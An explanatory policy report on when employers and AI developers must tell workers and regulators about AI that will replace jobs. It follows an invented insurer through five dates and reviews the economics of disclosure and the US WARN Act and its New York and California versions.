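# Disclosure of planned AI deployment to workers and regulators

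## Who knows what about a planned AI deployment, and when

Disclosure duties require employers, and sometimes AI developers, to tell workers or public authorities about AI that will take over work people now do. Most of the current rules are older than the technology. Every country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, requires firms to warn workers before a layoff, as Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues note in *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (2024). The best-known US law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988, gives the staff of large employers two months' notice. European Union (EU) law also requires employers to consult employees' representatives. In 2025, California and New York enacted reporting duties for companies that build the most capable AI models, and similar EU rules took effect, but these are all aimed at catastrophic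 risks more than at jobs.

In the second quarter of 2026, 47 percent of US employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from 41 percent a quarter earlier (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). How much warning people get before such tools change their jobs depends on who knows of the change first and how long they keep it to themselves.

### Five dates at an insurer

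Calder Mutual is an invented insurer with 9,000 staff, including 800 claims workers in New York State and 400 in Germany. Over about 18 months, it cuts 500 claims jobs and gives the work to an AI agent, a system that takes a goal, chooses its own tools and returns finished work. Real insurers are planning similar cuts. Allianz Partners, the travel insurance and assistance arm of the German insurer Allianz, plans to cut 1,500 to 1,800 of its more than 22,000 jobs and cites AI as a reason, according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026). Ergo, part of Munich Re, wants to cut about 1,000 jobs in Germany, partly because of AI.

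The capability date is the day a developer first has a model that can do a given kind of work, whether or not the model is released. In the Calder example, it falls in January. The developer's own tests show that an unreleased model can take a routine car claim from first report to payment. Calder, its staff and the labour ministry (in the US, the state and federal labor departments) don't know this. The developer's own knowledge may also be limited. A company that never tries its model on insurance work can pass the capability date without noticing, and it hasn't seen Calder's files or the unusual cases that take up much of a claims handler's time.

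The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months in internal use before their public release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that both companies now hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some of those debates are about whether to keep future frontier models inside the company.

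The AI regulator, meaning whichever public body oversees the developers, learns a little about planned deployments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, the California and New York laws and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. The two state laws require large developers to file confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models. In the EU, the detailed report on a model is due when the developer puts it on the market, and until then the regulator has mainly a general description of the developer's safety process. Regulators can also learn about a released model from user reports, outside researchers' tests and press coverage, but these sources don't exist for a model used only internally. Using a model to settle car claims does not count as a catastrophic risk under these laws,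 so the model's developer could file every summary on time without mentioning insurance jobs.

The model is released in June, and employers can then buy or use it. If the developer keeps the model in-house and sells only a claims service built on it, the release date for Calder is the launch of that service. Calder can now run trials, but it still knows less than the seller about how often the system fails and on what. Developers publish test scores and model cards (short documents on a model's abilities and limits), but a seller can choose what goes into them, a problem that *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) treats as a normal feature of AI markets. The developer may also be testing the successor model by then, in which case it again knows more than Calder about what is coming. The regulator receives fuller documents about the model, while the labour ministry learns only what the press reports.

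In September, Calder's head of claims asks for a costed proposal. This is the plan date, the day an employer decides on, or seriously considers, using AI for work its staff do. Within weeks, a spreadsheet lists 500 posts to cut, 200 by not replacing people who leave and 300 by layoff. No other document would be more useful to the claims handlers, but neither they nor the ministry knows it exists.

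In a survey of 750 US finance chiefs described by Fortune (2026), 44 percent planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026. The researchers estimated that the cuts would total about 502,000 jobs, or 0.4 percent of all jobs. Executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) expected AI to reduce headcount by 1.2 percent over three years. But firms often don't act on such expectations. In the New York Fed's 2025 survey of its region, 13 percent of service firms using AI expected it to influence layoffs within six months. About the same share had expected this a year earlier, but only 1 percent reported AI-related layoffs in 2025, according to Quartz's *Fed finds AI isn't rapidly replacing jobs yet*. The comparison is loose because the forecasts covered the six months after August 2024 and the reports covered the six months before August 2025. Even so, a rule requiring firms to announce every plan as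 soon as they made it would have raised many false alarms.

The system starts doing the work in March of the second year, which is the deployment date. The agent begins with broken windscreens, then moves on to collisions. Handlers can see their queues changing, but not everyone in a firm notices even that. In an earlier Gallup survey, 26 percent of staff without managerial duties did not know whether their organisation had adopted AI, against 16 percent of managers and 7 percent of leaders. Those who do know may have had no say. In *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing*, a survey by the US workforce organisation JFF, 56 percent of workers said their employer had not consulted them about how AI is used in their work.

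The developer can now see Calder's usage rising, but the ministry cannot. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) point out in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* that official evidence on AI adoption depends on what firms and individuals choose to report, while only the AI providers can gather reliable usage data. The AI regulator has files on the model but no particular reason to know that Calder bought it.

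The job-loss date, when the first affected worker leaves or loses hours, comes in June. By then the 300 have received their letters, and the ministry has a number if the layoff was large enough to count under the notice law, but the reason may still be undisclosed. HRD's *AI layoffs shatter trust in corporate leadership* reports a poll of 1,000 laid-off workers by the CV company Resume Genius, in which 22 percent said their employer had told them automation replaced their role and another 31 percent suspected it. Suspicion is weak evidence, and Resume Genius has a commercial interest in the subject. Nobody gets a letter about the 200 posts that Calder left empty. Unfilled posts may be more common than layoffs, though the public evidence for this comes from firms that agreed to answer a survey. In August 2026, 4 percent of AI-using service firms in the New York region said they had laid people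 off because of AI in the past six months, while about 15 percent said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026).

### Two gaps

Economists call it an information asymmetry when one side of a relationship lacks facts that matter to its choices and that the other side has. Calder's story contains two such asymmetries. Developers know more than employers and governments about what AI can do and will soon be able to do, and employers know more than their workers and governments about how they intend to use it.

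The two gaps need different rules because an employer cannot disclose what it has not yet learned. Calder, for example, could not have warned anyone in January. An employer's duty to disclose can start no earlier than the plan date. Any earlier warning has to come from the developer, who knows nothing about Calder's staffing. A law that covers only one of them would not require the other to disclose anything.

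In real cases, the dates will also occur in different orders. A developer may give large customers an early trial, so that the plan date comes before the release date. A firm may stop hiring or cut staff because it expects a system it has not yet installed. Calder went nine months from release to deployment, but a sudden capability jump, in which AI becomes able to do a kind of work within weeks, could make the middle three dates nearly coincide.

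### What earlier knowledge is good for

Workers who are given notice can look for another job while still drawing a salary. The best evidence comes from Sweden, where collective agreements give workers over 55 a longer notice period. Cederlöf and colleagues compared laid-off workers on either side of that age and found that each extra month of notice raised pay in the next job by 1.7 percent and did not increase the time people took to find that job. They estimate that searching while employed is 12 to 25 percent more effective than searching while unemployed. Unemployed applicants face stigma and feel pressure to accept a worse offer, according to Stockholm University's *Longer layoff notices boost job quality and cut unemployment, but hurt productivity* (2024). However, the productivity of workers under notice fell by about a third.

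How far this applies to Calder is uncertain. The Swedish workers lost their jobs in ordinary layoffs, when other firms were still hiring for similar work. A claims handler with four months' warning may apply to a rival insurer that bought the same AI agent and may also need fewer claims handlers.

Retraining matters more in that case, and it takes longer than a job search. Gupta and Kumar (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* that help before people lose their jobs works better than help after the layoff notice, but their study models which occupations AI could displace and does not test retraining. Just over a third of the AI-using service firms in the New York Fed's survey said they retrain workers. Most of those firms were teaching staff to do their present jobs with AI, which is little use to someone whose present job is due to be cut.

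Workers' representatives can bargain if they hear early enough. Allianz Partners negotiated for six months with its works councils, which employees elect to represent them, before its chief executive spoke about the job cuts in Munich in July 2026. The company expects to make the cuts through severance agreements, early retirement and similar options, and has offered voluntary leave in Spain, France, Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries. Nobody knows what the terms would have been without the talks, but early retirement is hard to arrange for workers who have already left.

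A labour ministry can budget for unemployment benefits and send advisers to the right towns. In *Advance layoff notices and aggregate job loss*, Krolikowski and Lunsford (2024) found that the number of workers covered by US WARN notices rises before state unemployment claims do, and that adding the notices improves forecasts of the unemployment rate. An AI regulator that heard in January what the model could do might tell the ministry, which could then look at towns that depend on insurance jobs before any insurer had a plan to deploy it.

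Employers can benefit too. If Calder had known in January, it could have stopped hiring trainee handlers then instead of laying them off 17 months later. But it could also have used the extra time to cut jobs sooner, so closing the first gap helps workers only if something closes the second as well.

### From notice to co-determination

Duties on employers form a ladder, and each rung gives workers a stronger hand than the one below.

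| Duty | What the employer owes | What it would mean at Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A statement that job losses are coming, a fixed time ahead | 300 handlers get letters; the decision stands |
| Information | Data that lets workers' representatives examine the plan | The works council sees the trial results and the staffing forecast |
| Consultation | A dialogue with the representatives before the decision is final | The council proposes moving 100 handlers to disputed claims; Calder must hear it out and may refuse |
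| Co-determination | The representatives' agreement, or else negotiation or arbitration | Calder cannot switch the agent on until the two sides settle |

The EU directive on informing and consulting employees defines the middle rungs, information and consultation (EUR-Lex, 2015). Information means the employer gives employee representatives data so they can study the subject, and consultation means "the exchange of views and establishment of dialogue". According to Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, the subjects include how employment in the firm is likely to develop and any measures it is considering in anticipation. On paper, this applies as early as Calder's September, long before anyone gets a letter.

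A one-off notice is triggered by an event and tells particular people about a particular loss. A recurring report is due on a regular schedule, usually goes to a public authority and covers the whole firm, so it can include the 200 posts that Calder never refilled. Gupta and Kumar think this kind of gradual reduction is the more typical effect of AI agents, and note that WARN thresholds miss it. But a report may arrive too late for any single worker to act on. Kwon and Casper raise a similar difficulty with developers' quarterly summaries, because if a developer assesses a system in January and then alters it daily through February, it may be a different system by March.

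### What a drafter has to decide

Anyone who writes such a duty has six choices to make, whatever the country.

- Trigger: the event that sets the duty off. The plan date gives the most warning and is the easiest to dispute, since a firm can always say it was only thinking. A layoff is easy to prove, and a size threshold lets the quiet cuts through.
- Timing: how long before the event, and whether once or at intervals. Two months suits a job search better than it suits retraining.
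- Content. A headcount is simple to state. Whether AI caused the loss is much harder, because most reorganisations have several causes and the employer picks which to name.
- Recipient: the workers themselves, their representatives, the ministry, the AI regulator or the public. The handlers need to know about their own jobs, and the ministry mostly needs totals by place and occupation.
- Confidentiality. Calder's spreadsheet would interest its competitors, and details of an unreleased model would interest hackers and rival developers. A drafter can let the recipient see such things and forbid it to pass them on, at some cost to the people left out.
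- Penalty: what silence costs. In Sweden and the US an employer and a worker may agree to swap notice for severance pay, so a firm that can put a price on silence will sometimes choose to pay it.

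## Deciding whether disclosure should be compulsory

Before settling triggers or deadlines, a drafter needs a reason to compel firms to disclose their AI plans. The case for voluntary disclosure is better than it first looks. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that firms will reveal what they know without any law, provided that people can check the information and revealing it costs little, because people treat silence as bad news.

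### How silence gives a firm away

Imagine five insurers competing for the same claims handlers. One plans no AI-related cuts next year, and the others plan to cut 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of their claims jobs. Each knows its own plan, while the handlers know only the range. An insurer may keep quiet but cannot lie. Handlers want an extra $100 a year in pay for every percentage point of risk of losing their job.

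If all five keep quiet, handlers assume each plans the average cut of 20 percent, and every insurer pays an extra $2,000 a head. The insurer with no planned cuts can save all of that by publishing its plan, and the one planning 10 percent can save half. Once those two publish, the average among the silent insurers is 30 percent and silence costs $3,000, so the insurer planning 20 percent publishes as well. The average then rises to 35 percent, and the insurer planning 30 percent publishes too. Only the insurer planning 40 percent is left, and handlers can infer its plan from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

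If firms behaved this way, a government would only have to punish false statements and keep disclosure cheap. But Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, point out that voluntary disclosure is far from complete in the industries researchers have studied. They tested the argument in a laboratory game. One player saw a number and could reveal or withhold it, but could not lie about it. The other player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. People played 45 rounds, switching partners and roles, so they had many chances to learn.

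The players still did not behave as the theory predicted. Those who held the number revealed it too rarely, and most guessers guessed too high when they were told nothing. Telling guessers the average of the revealed numbers made no difference, but telling them how often players had revealed each number improved their guesses and led to more disclosure. A labour ministry could publish something similar, such as the share of firms in each industry that had disclosed a plan before cutting jobs. Claims handlers have a harder task than the guessers, however, who at least knew that the other player had a number.

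### Why employers can keep quiet

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway when disclosure has a cost. Suppose that publishing a plan costs each insurer $1,200 a head because rivals learn from it. The insurers planning cuts of 0 and 10 percent still publish. The one planning 20 percent keeps quiet, because with extra wages included it would pay $3,200 a head if it published and $3,000 if it didn't. The insurers planning 30 and 40 percent also keep quiet, so the handlers who most need a warning don't get one. Such a cost is realistic, because competitors can learn from a staffing plan how much work a firm expects its AI system to do, and some of that may be a trade secret.

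In 1985, Ronald Dye added that firms may also stay silent because outsiders may not know whether they have anything to disclose. Suppose the $1,200 cost is removed and there are 15 more insurers, which have no plan and no way to prove it. The insurer that has reviewed its claims work and ruled out cuts can still publish its review, but the four that plan cuts can now hide among the 15. The average risk across these 19 silent insurers is about 5 percent, so silence costs each of them roughly $530 a head. Publishing would cost even the insurer planning 10 percent cuts $1,000 a head, so all four stay silent. The 15 insurers with no plan also pay roughly $530 a head, for a risk their staff don't face.

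Dye's argument probably fits AI better than Verrecchia's, because many employers have not decided what to do. It will fit less well as more employers make plans. If only one insurer had no plan, the firms planning cuts of 10 and 20 percent would publish, and only the two planning the largest cuts would keep quiet.

A firm can also avoid having anything to disclose. Jin and colleagues mention a theory that sellers may choose not to collect data on their products so that nobody can later demand it. Calder's head of claims could do the same by putting off the costed proposal or discussing it only by phone. This would also get round a legal duty that began with a written plan. And a firm with good news may still keep quiet if it expects worse news later. An insurer that announces this year that AI will not lead to job losses will find it harder to say nothing next year.

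In the example, handlers can only ask for more money. Real staff can also quit, strike, refuse to help train the system or, like the Swedish workers under notice, get less done. The people with the best offers elsewhere are likely to leave first, and Calder needs some of them until the agent takes over. The unravelling argument also assumes that everyone agrees on which news is good. A plan to cut 40 percent of claims jobs is bad news for handlers and may be very good news for shareholders, and a public statement reaches both.

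### When sharing information pays

Sharing bad news can also help an employer, because workers who believe it may make concessions. Freeman and Lazear (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, built a simple model of a firm that closes in bad times unless its staff work fast. Managers want the fast pace in good times too, but staff prefer a normal pace and would speed up only to save the firm. Managers therefore gain from claiming that times are bad even when they aren't, so the staff don't believe them.

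Suppose a job is worth 10 to a worker at the normal pace, 7 at the fast pace and 2 if the firm closes. Business is good 80 percent of the time, and in bad times the firm survives only if its workers speed up. If workers can't tell good times from bad, always insisting on the normal pace gives them 8.4 on average (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2), compared with 7 for always working fast. So they insist on the normal pace, and in bad times the firm closes, although its workers would rather have worked fast than lost their jobs. A works council with the right to see the accounts solves this. Workers speed up only in bad times, their average rises to 9.4 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7) and the firm survives.

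The result changes if the probability of good times is only 50 percent. Insisting on the normal pace is then worth 6 on average, so workers without information always work fast. With access to the accounts, they could slow down in good times and raise their average to 8.5, at the owners' expense. In general, workers without information insist on the normal pace when the probability of good times is above (U<sub>F</sub> − U<sub>0</sub>) / (U<sub>N</sub> − U<sub>0</sub>), where U<sub>N</sub>, U<sub>F</sub> and U<sub>0</sub> are the values of the normal pace, the fast pace and leaving. Owners gain from disclosing the accounts when the probability is above this threshold, here 62.5 percent, and lose when it is below.

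In this model, workers who make a concession keep their jobs. At Calder, that might apply to handlers who could move to disputed claims or check the agent's decisions. Workers who will lose their jobs whatever they agree to have little reason to cooperate. Information can still help them leave in time, but the employer gains nothing from that.

Freeman and Lazear also expect talks to produce new solutions when each side knows something the other doesn't, provided the talks don't take too long. Calder knows how its trials went, and the handlers know which claims look routine but turn out not to be.

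If councils are so useful, it is odd that most Western European countries have to require them. Freeman and Lazear's explanation is that power over decisions changes how the two sides divide the gains as well as how large the gains are. An owner would rather have a quarter of a 12-inch pie than an eighth of a 16-inch one. (By area, that is 28 square inches against 25.) Write *R*(*x*) for the total gain when the council has power *x*, and *T*(*x*) for the workers' share. The owner picks the *x* that maximises (1 − *T*)*R*, which happens where

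*R*′ = *T*′*R* / (1 − *T*).

The right-hand side is positive because more power gives workers a larger share. So *R* is still rising at the level of power the owner chooses, and a stronger council would have produced more in total. If running a council also has fixed costs, the owner may not set one up. Workers ask for too much power, so a law that sets the council's power somewhere between what the two sides want will tend to do better than either side's choice.

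One objection is that workers could accept lower pay in return for a stronger council. Freeman and Lazear rule this out by assuming that workers and the firm can adjust only the council's power. They also point out that the problem shrinks where unions and employers settle pay outside the firm, because the council then has less influence over how the gains are divided.

American history offers some support for making disclosure compulsory. In the 1920s, many US firms set up councils voluntarily, and at their peak these covered about 10 percent of workers in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. Employers consulted the councils but did not let them see the company's finances. Most of the councils disappeared within a decade or so, and many firms cut wages and jobs unilaterally when times got worse. Freeman and Lazear expect cooperation to fail when a firm thinks the relationship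 may be ending. A firm planning to replace its claims handlers with AI is in that position.

When they wrote, there was little evidence that information raises the joint gain. They had interviews with managers who believed it did, and a study of Japanese consultation committees that linked more effective committees to higher profits. But profitable firms may find it easier to run good committees. The model is a reasonable argument for compulsory disclosure, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

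### Employers that overstate AI

Employers may also claim to use more AI than they do, because investors tend to prefer a story about new technology to one about weak sales. *SB 951* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyzes a bill that would make employers report large layoffs caused by AI. According to the committee, 59 percent of 1,000 US hiring managers admitted that they "intentionally emphasized AI" when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes.

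The number comes from *The Great Turnover* (2026), a press release from the CV website Resume.org. The trade publication HR Dive reported it along with the reason, that AI "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints do. A second CV website published the same results and presented them as its own survey, so the two websites are not independent sources.

The survey is weak. An online polling platform ran it in December 2025. The 59 percent combines 17 percent who said the description fitted their company exactly and 42 percent who said it fitted somewhat. The description seems to have joined two claims, that the company stresses AI and that it does so because money troubles sound worse, so a manager who agreed with only one had no obvious answer. Respondents spoke for their whole company, though many hiring managers have no part in writing layoff announcements. The company behind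 the survey also earns money from people who are worried about finding work.

Still, the other answers are consistent with some exaggeration. AI was the most common reason given for expected layoffs, at 44 percent, but only 9 percent of respondents said that it had fully replaced any roles at their company. Both figures can be accurate, since AI can take over part of a job and leave a firm needing fewer people. The survey is reasonable evidence that hiring managers recognise the practice, but it doesn't show how many layoffs attributed to AI had another cause.

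The press can also call layoffs AI-related when a company cuts jobs to pay for AI, even if AI has automated none of those jobs. For example, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of recent layoffs includes Oracle's 30,000 job cuts, which were meant to help pay for the company's AI infrastructure.

Firms describe AI's role in job cuts differently to different audiences. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 US job cuts in 2025 that employers attributed to AI in their announcements. Yet none of the more than 160 layoff notices filed in New York after the state began asking about AI blamed it alone, according to an industry group that opposes the California bill. The two counts cover different places and periods, so they can't be compared directly, but employers have very different reasons to mention AI in an announcement meant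 for investors than on a legal form.

Compulsory disclosure helps here only if employers are penalized for falsely citing AI, as they are for staying silent. Otherwise the ministry will collect only what employers already say in their press releases. The same industry group complains that the California bill, as it stood in June, imposed duties on AI layoffs that did not apply to ordinary layoffs of the same size. It has a point, because a duty that applies only when an employer cites AI gives the employer a reason to cite another cause.

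### Employers that underestimate AI

Even an honest employer's disclosure may be inaccurate, because its beliefs about AI may be wrong. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested this on German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. They emailed more than 80,000 addresses from the official register and received 1,736 usable answers, mostly from small firms, with a median of nine employees.

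Respondents first estimated what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations could already be automated. The researchers then split them at random into four groups. Respondents in one group saw only their own answers. The other groups also saw estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, for the two lower-skilled occupations, the two higher-skilled ones or all four. The institute's estimates were 100 percent for tax clerks, 80 percent for certified tax assistants, 62 percent for tax advisers and 57 percent for auditors. Everyone then gave a new estimate and answered questions about the firm's plans.

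Nearly all respondents' initial estimates were lower than the institute's. For tax clerks, 99.3 percent of respondents guessed lower, but even an answer of 99 percent counted as an underestimate. The result for auditors is more informative, because the institute's figure was 57 percent, which left plenty of room to guess too high, and 89.1 percent still guessed lower.

The institute's figures are also imperfect. They give the share of core tasks that a computer could do without help, and they count every task equally, however much time it takes. They come from 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Employers' beliefs may have caught up or fallen further behind.

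Respondents who saw all four estimates raised their own by 13.1 percentage points for tax clerks and 9.3 points for auditors. Their hiring and firing plans hardly changed, and the researchers found no detectable change in job adverts from April to August 2025. But the share planning to adopt AI rose by 9.4 points from 71 percent, and the share planning more staff training rose by about 5 points from 76 percent. The new information raised employers' expected profit growth by 2.6 points and their expected wage growth by 0.3 points.

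Conditions in German tax advice made layoffs unlikely. There were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023, the government fixes many of the fees, and some filings legally require a licensed adviser. A firm that can process more clients at a fixed price has good reason to keep its staff. Calder has a fairly steady number of claims to settle, so it might react differently to the same news.

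The experiment suggests that a duty to disclose plans would have revealed little at these firms in early 2025, because they had little to disclose. It also suggests that telling employers what AI can do speeds up adoption before it changes staffing, and that employers expect to keep most of the benefit. That adds to the case for giving workers the same information at the same time.

### Uncertain plans and unchanged incentives

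Firms' plans for AI can change, so early disclosure can mislead workers. In the New York Fed's surveys, far more firms expected AI to influence layoffs than later reported any such layoffs. If those firms had notified their staff immediately, some people would have left jobs that were never at risk, and others might have ignored a later notice even if it was accurate.

Early disclosure can reveal plans to competitors, and the forecasts may be wrong, but these risks are a stronger argument against telling all staff than against telling a works council. Freeman and Lazear report that European works councillors receive some information in confidence so that competitors don't learn it. A council can also ask what would have to happen for a forecast to come true, which a worker who receives a letter usually can't. But telling only the council does not help workers who want to start looking for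 another job, so the duty needs a later stage at which staff are told too.

Silence doesn't keep people calm either, as the suspicions in the Resume Genius poll suggest. In the example with 20 insurers, the 15 with no plan were harmed by suspicions they could not disprove. A compulsory return would help them, because a signed statement of "no plan", with a penalty for lying, would let them prove they had none. This seems to me the strongest reason to compel disclosure from every large employer, not only those about to cut jobs.

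The other objection is that knowing the effects of automation may not change what firms do. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which every firm knows exactly what automation will do to all of them, and they automate too much anyway. They do so because laid-off workers are also customers. A firm that replaces its staff keeps the whole saving, while the lost spending is spread across every firm in the industry.

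Under their illustrative values, a task costs $100 in wages and $30 with AI, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay and spend half their income in the industry. Automating the task saves the firm $70 and removes $35 of spending from the industry. With seven firms, the one that automates bears only $5 of that loss.

Each further task is harder to automate, so a firm eventually stops. If *s* is the saving from automating a task, *l* the spending lost when a task is automated, *N* the number of firms and *k* the rate at which the difficulty rises, each firm automates a share (*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. The share that would maximise the firms' joint profit is (*s* − *l*)/*k*. With *k* at $100, firms automate 65 percent of tasks, although automating 35 percent would earn them more. A firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do, so publishing everyone's plans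 would not change it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model one industry over one period, with identical firms, and assume that owners spend nothing in it. If displaced workers quickly found equally good jobs, the problem would disappear. They accept that the effect may be too small to detect if new jobs keep pace with automation. But they are right that a disclosure law will not stop a firm that profits from replacing its staff, and nobody should promise that it will.

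Disclosure can still help in two ways within the model. Workers who hear early may find better jobs, and the more of their pay they recover, the less their spending falls. Raising the recovered share from 30 to 40 percent would narrow the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly from 30 percentage points to about 26. The tax on each automated task that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer also depends on disclosure. Rival firms cannot see how much of each other's work AI does, which is one reason a voluntary pact to hold back would fail, but a tax authority can require firms to report it.

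## Setting a notice period before layoffs

Notice is the least demanding of employers' duties. In the US, the duty comes from the WARN Act, which took effect in February 1989, and from state laws that extend it.

### How the WARN Act works

The Labor Department's regulations, eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), cover businesses and non-profits with at least 100 employees, not counting part-time staff. "Part-time" includes anyone who has worked there for fewer than six of the past 12 months, whatever their hours. The regulations also cover employers with 100 or more employees, including part-time staff, who together work at least 4,000 hours a week.

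Two events require a covered employer to give notice. One is a plant closing, which is the shutdown of a site, or of a unit within it, that costs at least 50 people their jobs within 30 days. Offices count as plants, and a unit can be a "specific work function". An insurer that automated claims intake at one office could owe notice even if the office stayed open and kept a few intake staff.

The other event is a mass layoff, which is any other cut at a single site in which at least 50 people, and at least 33 percent of the site's workforce, lose their jobs within 30 days. The 33 percent requirement does not apply if at least 500 people lose their jobs.

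The definition of a lost job matters as much as these numbers. It includes dismissals, layoffs of more than six months, and cuts of more than half to a worker's hours for six months. It excludes resignations, retirements, dismissals for misconduct, and transfers into the employer's own retraining programme, unless the transfer is a way of forcing someone out.

Employers could avoid these thresholds by splitting a layoff into pieces, so the regulations also add up smaller cuts at the same site over any 90 days. *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, gives the example of a company with 150 staff that lays off 20 people three times within 90 days. The total is 60 people, or 40 percent of staff, so all of them should get notice. If the company instead lays off 20, then 20, then 60, only the last 60 should get notice,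 because that layoff meets the thresholds on its own and isn't added to the two smaller ones, which together fall short. The regulations also don't add cuts together if the employer proves that they had separate causes.

Notice must arrive at least 60 days before the first job ends, and people who leave later must also get a full 60 days. The employer must notify the union, or each affected worker if there is no union, as well as the state office that helps laid-off workers and the head of the local government. It must tell workers without a union when they will leave, whether the cut is permanent, whether they may take a less senior colleague's job, and whom to call. The employer need not give a reason for the layoff.

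The 60-day notice period is counted back from the date of the job loss, regardless of when the employer planned it. Calder costed its cuts in September and laid people off the following June, so federal notice would have been due in April, when the AI agent was already in use. Announcing in September that layoffs might follow a successful trial would not have met the requirement. Conditional notice is valid only if it depends on a definite event, such as a contract not being renewed, that will necessarily lead to the layoff. An employer also cannot meet the requirement by printing a routine warning on every payslip.

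### When an employer may give less notice

An employer may give less than 60 days' notice in three situations. It has to prove that the exception applies, give as much notice as it can, and briefly state why the notice is short.

The faltering company exception applies only to closings. The employer must have been seeking money or business when notice was due, with a realistic chance of getting enough to keep the site open. It must also have reasonably believed that announcing the closure would scare off the lender or customer. A company with healthy reserves can't qualify by pointing to one office's poor finances.

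The natural disaster exception applies when a flood, earthquake or similar event directly causes the layoff. If the event causes the layoff only indirectly, the employer has to rely on the exception for unforeseeable business circumstances.

The WARN Act's exception for unforeseeable business circumstances covers layoffs whose cause the employer could not reasonably have foreseen 60 days earlier. The regulations give examples such as a main client suddenly cancelling its contract, a strike at a major supplier or a dramatic economic downturn. The test is whether the employer used the "commercially reasonable business judgment" of a similar employer predicting demand in the same market, so an employer can't claim the exception for something its competitors foresaw. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruling on the collapse of the jet maker Eclipse Aviation, held that employers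 must give notice once a layoff becomes more likely than not, rather than merely possible. An employer that chooses to adopt AI will usually find it hard to argue that the resulting layoffs were unforeseeable, though a sudden leap in the technology would be a less clear case.

The pandemic showed how far this exception can shorten notice periods. Krolikowski and Lunsford's research on WARN notices from 1990 to 2021 found that the median notice was usually about 60 days, but fell to roughly zero in March 2020 and did not return to 60 until January 2021. According to Revelio Labs' *Warning Layoffs Ahead*, only 13 percent of the notices filed in 2020 came at least 60 days before the layoffs.

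### New York and California

Several states have their own versions of the act, often with lower thresholds.

| | Federal | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employers with 100 or more employees | Employers with 50 or more employees in the state | Sites with 75 or more employees |
| Closing | 50 jobs lost | 25 jobs lost | Any closing of a covered site |
| Mass layoff | 50 jobs and 33 percent of the site, or 500 jobs | 25 jobs and 33 percent of the site, or 250 jobs | 50 jobs, whatever the percentage |
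| Notice | 60 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Excuses for a mass layoff | Unforeseeable business circumstances, natural disaster | Similar to the federal ones | Physical calamity or act of war |

Suppose all 300 of Calder's layoffs fall on one office with 1,200 staff. That is 25 percent of the office and fewer than 500 people, so federal law requires no notice. New York requires 90 days' notice because more than 250 people are losing their jobs, and California would require 60.

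New York's longer, 90-day notice period also applies to relocations and reductions in working hours, according to Law and the Workplace's *Workplace Restructuring and WARN*. At Calder, that period would mean sending the letters earlier, in March, the month the agent starts work.

California's law is stricter about exceptions to the notice period. An employer that loses its main client overnight can give short notice of a mass layoff under federal law but still owes the full 60 days in California. SB 951, the California bill on layoffs caused by AI, became law in September 2026. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), adds questions about AI to the notice but leaves the thresholds and the 60 days unchanged. Since January 2026, California employers have also had to state whether they will arrange help for laid-off workers, and through whom, as California EDD's *Amendments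 to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026) explains.

House Democrats introduced the Fair Warning Act in late 2025. Law and the Workplace's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN* (2026) calls it the first significant rewrite of the federal WARN Act since 1988.

### A site that loses 180 posts without notice

An office has 600 full-time staff. Over a year, its owner gives more and more of the work to AI. Each month six people resign or retire and are not replaced, and on the last day the owner lays off nine more. By the end of December, the office has lost 72 posts to unfilled vacancies and 108 to layoffs, a total of 180, or 30 percent.

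Federal law doesn't require notice of the 72 layoffs as long as the owner reduces every team without closing any. The layoffs never exceed 18 in any 30 days or 36 in any 90 days, and a mass layoff at this office would take about 198.

The owner does not need to use small batches. All 180 people could be laid off in one afternoon without triggering federal notice of a mass layoff, because 30 percent is below the 33 percent threshold. New York's law has the same gap, since 180 is also below its alternative threshold of 250.

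California requires notice for a layoff of 50 people at once, but it counts only layoffs within a 30-day period. An employer could therefore lay off 108 people without having to give notice, in three batches of 36, each more than a month apart.

Some employers that cut jobs this way aren't trying to avoid the law. A business may trim jobs over several months without knowing at the start how many it will cut, as the employment lawyer John Cernelich told Bloomberg Government in *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts*. This is likely with AI, because employers learn what a system can do by using it. But lawyers told GAO that some employers manipulate the numbers or time their layoffs to stay below the thresholds, and that employees struggle to tell when this has happened.

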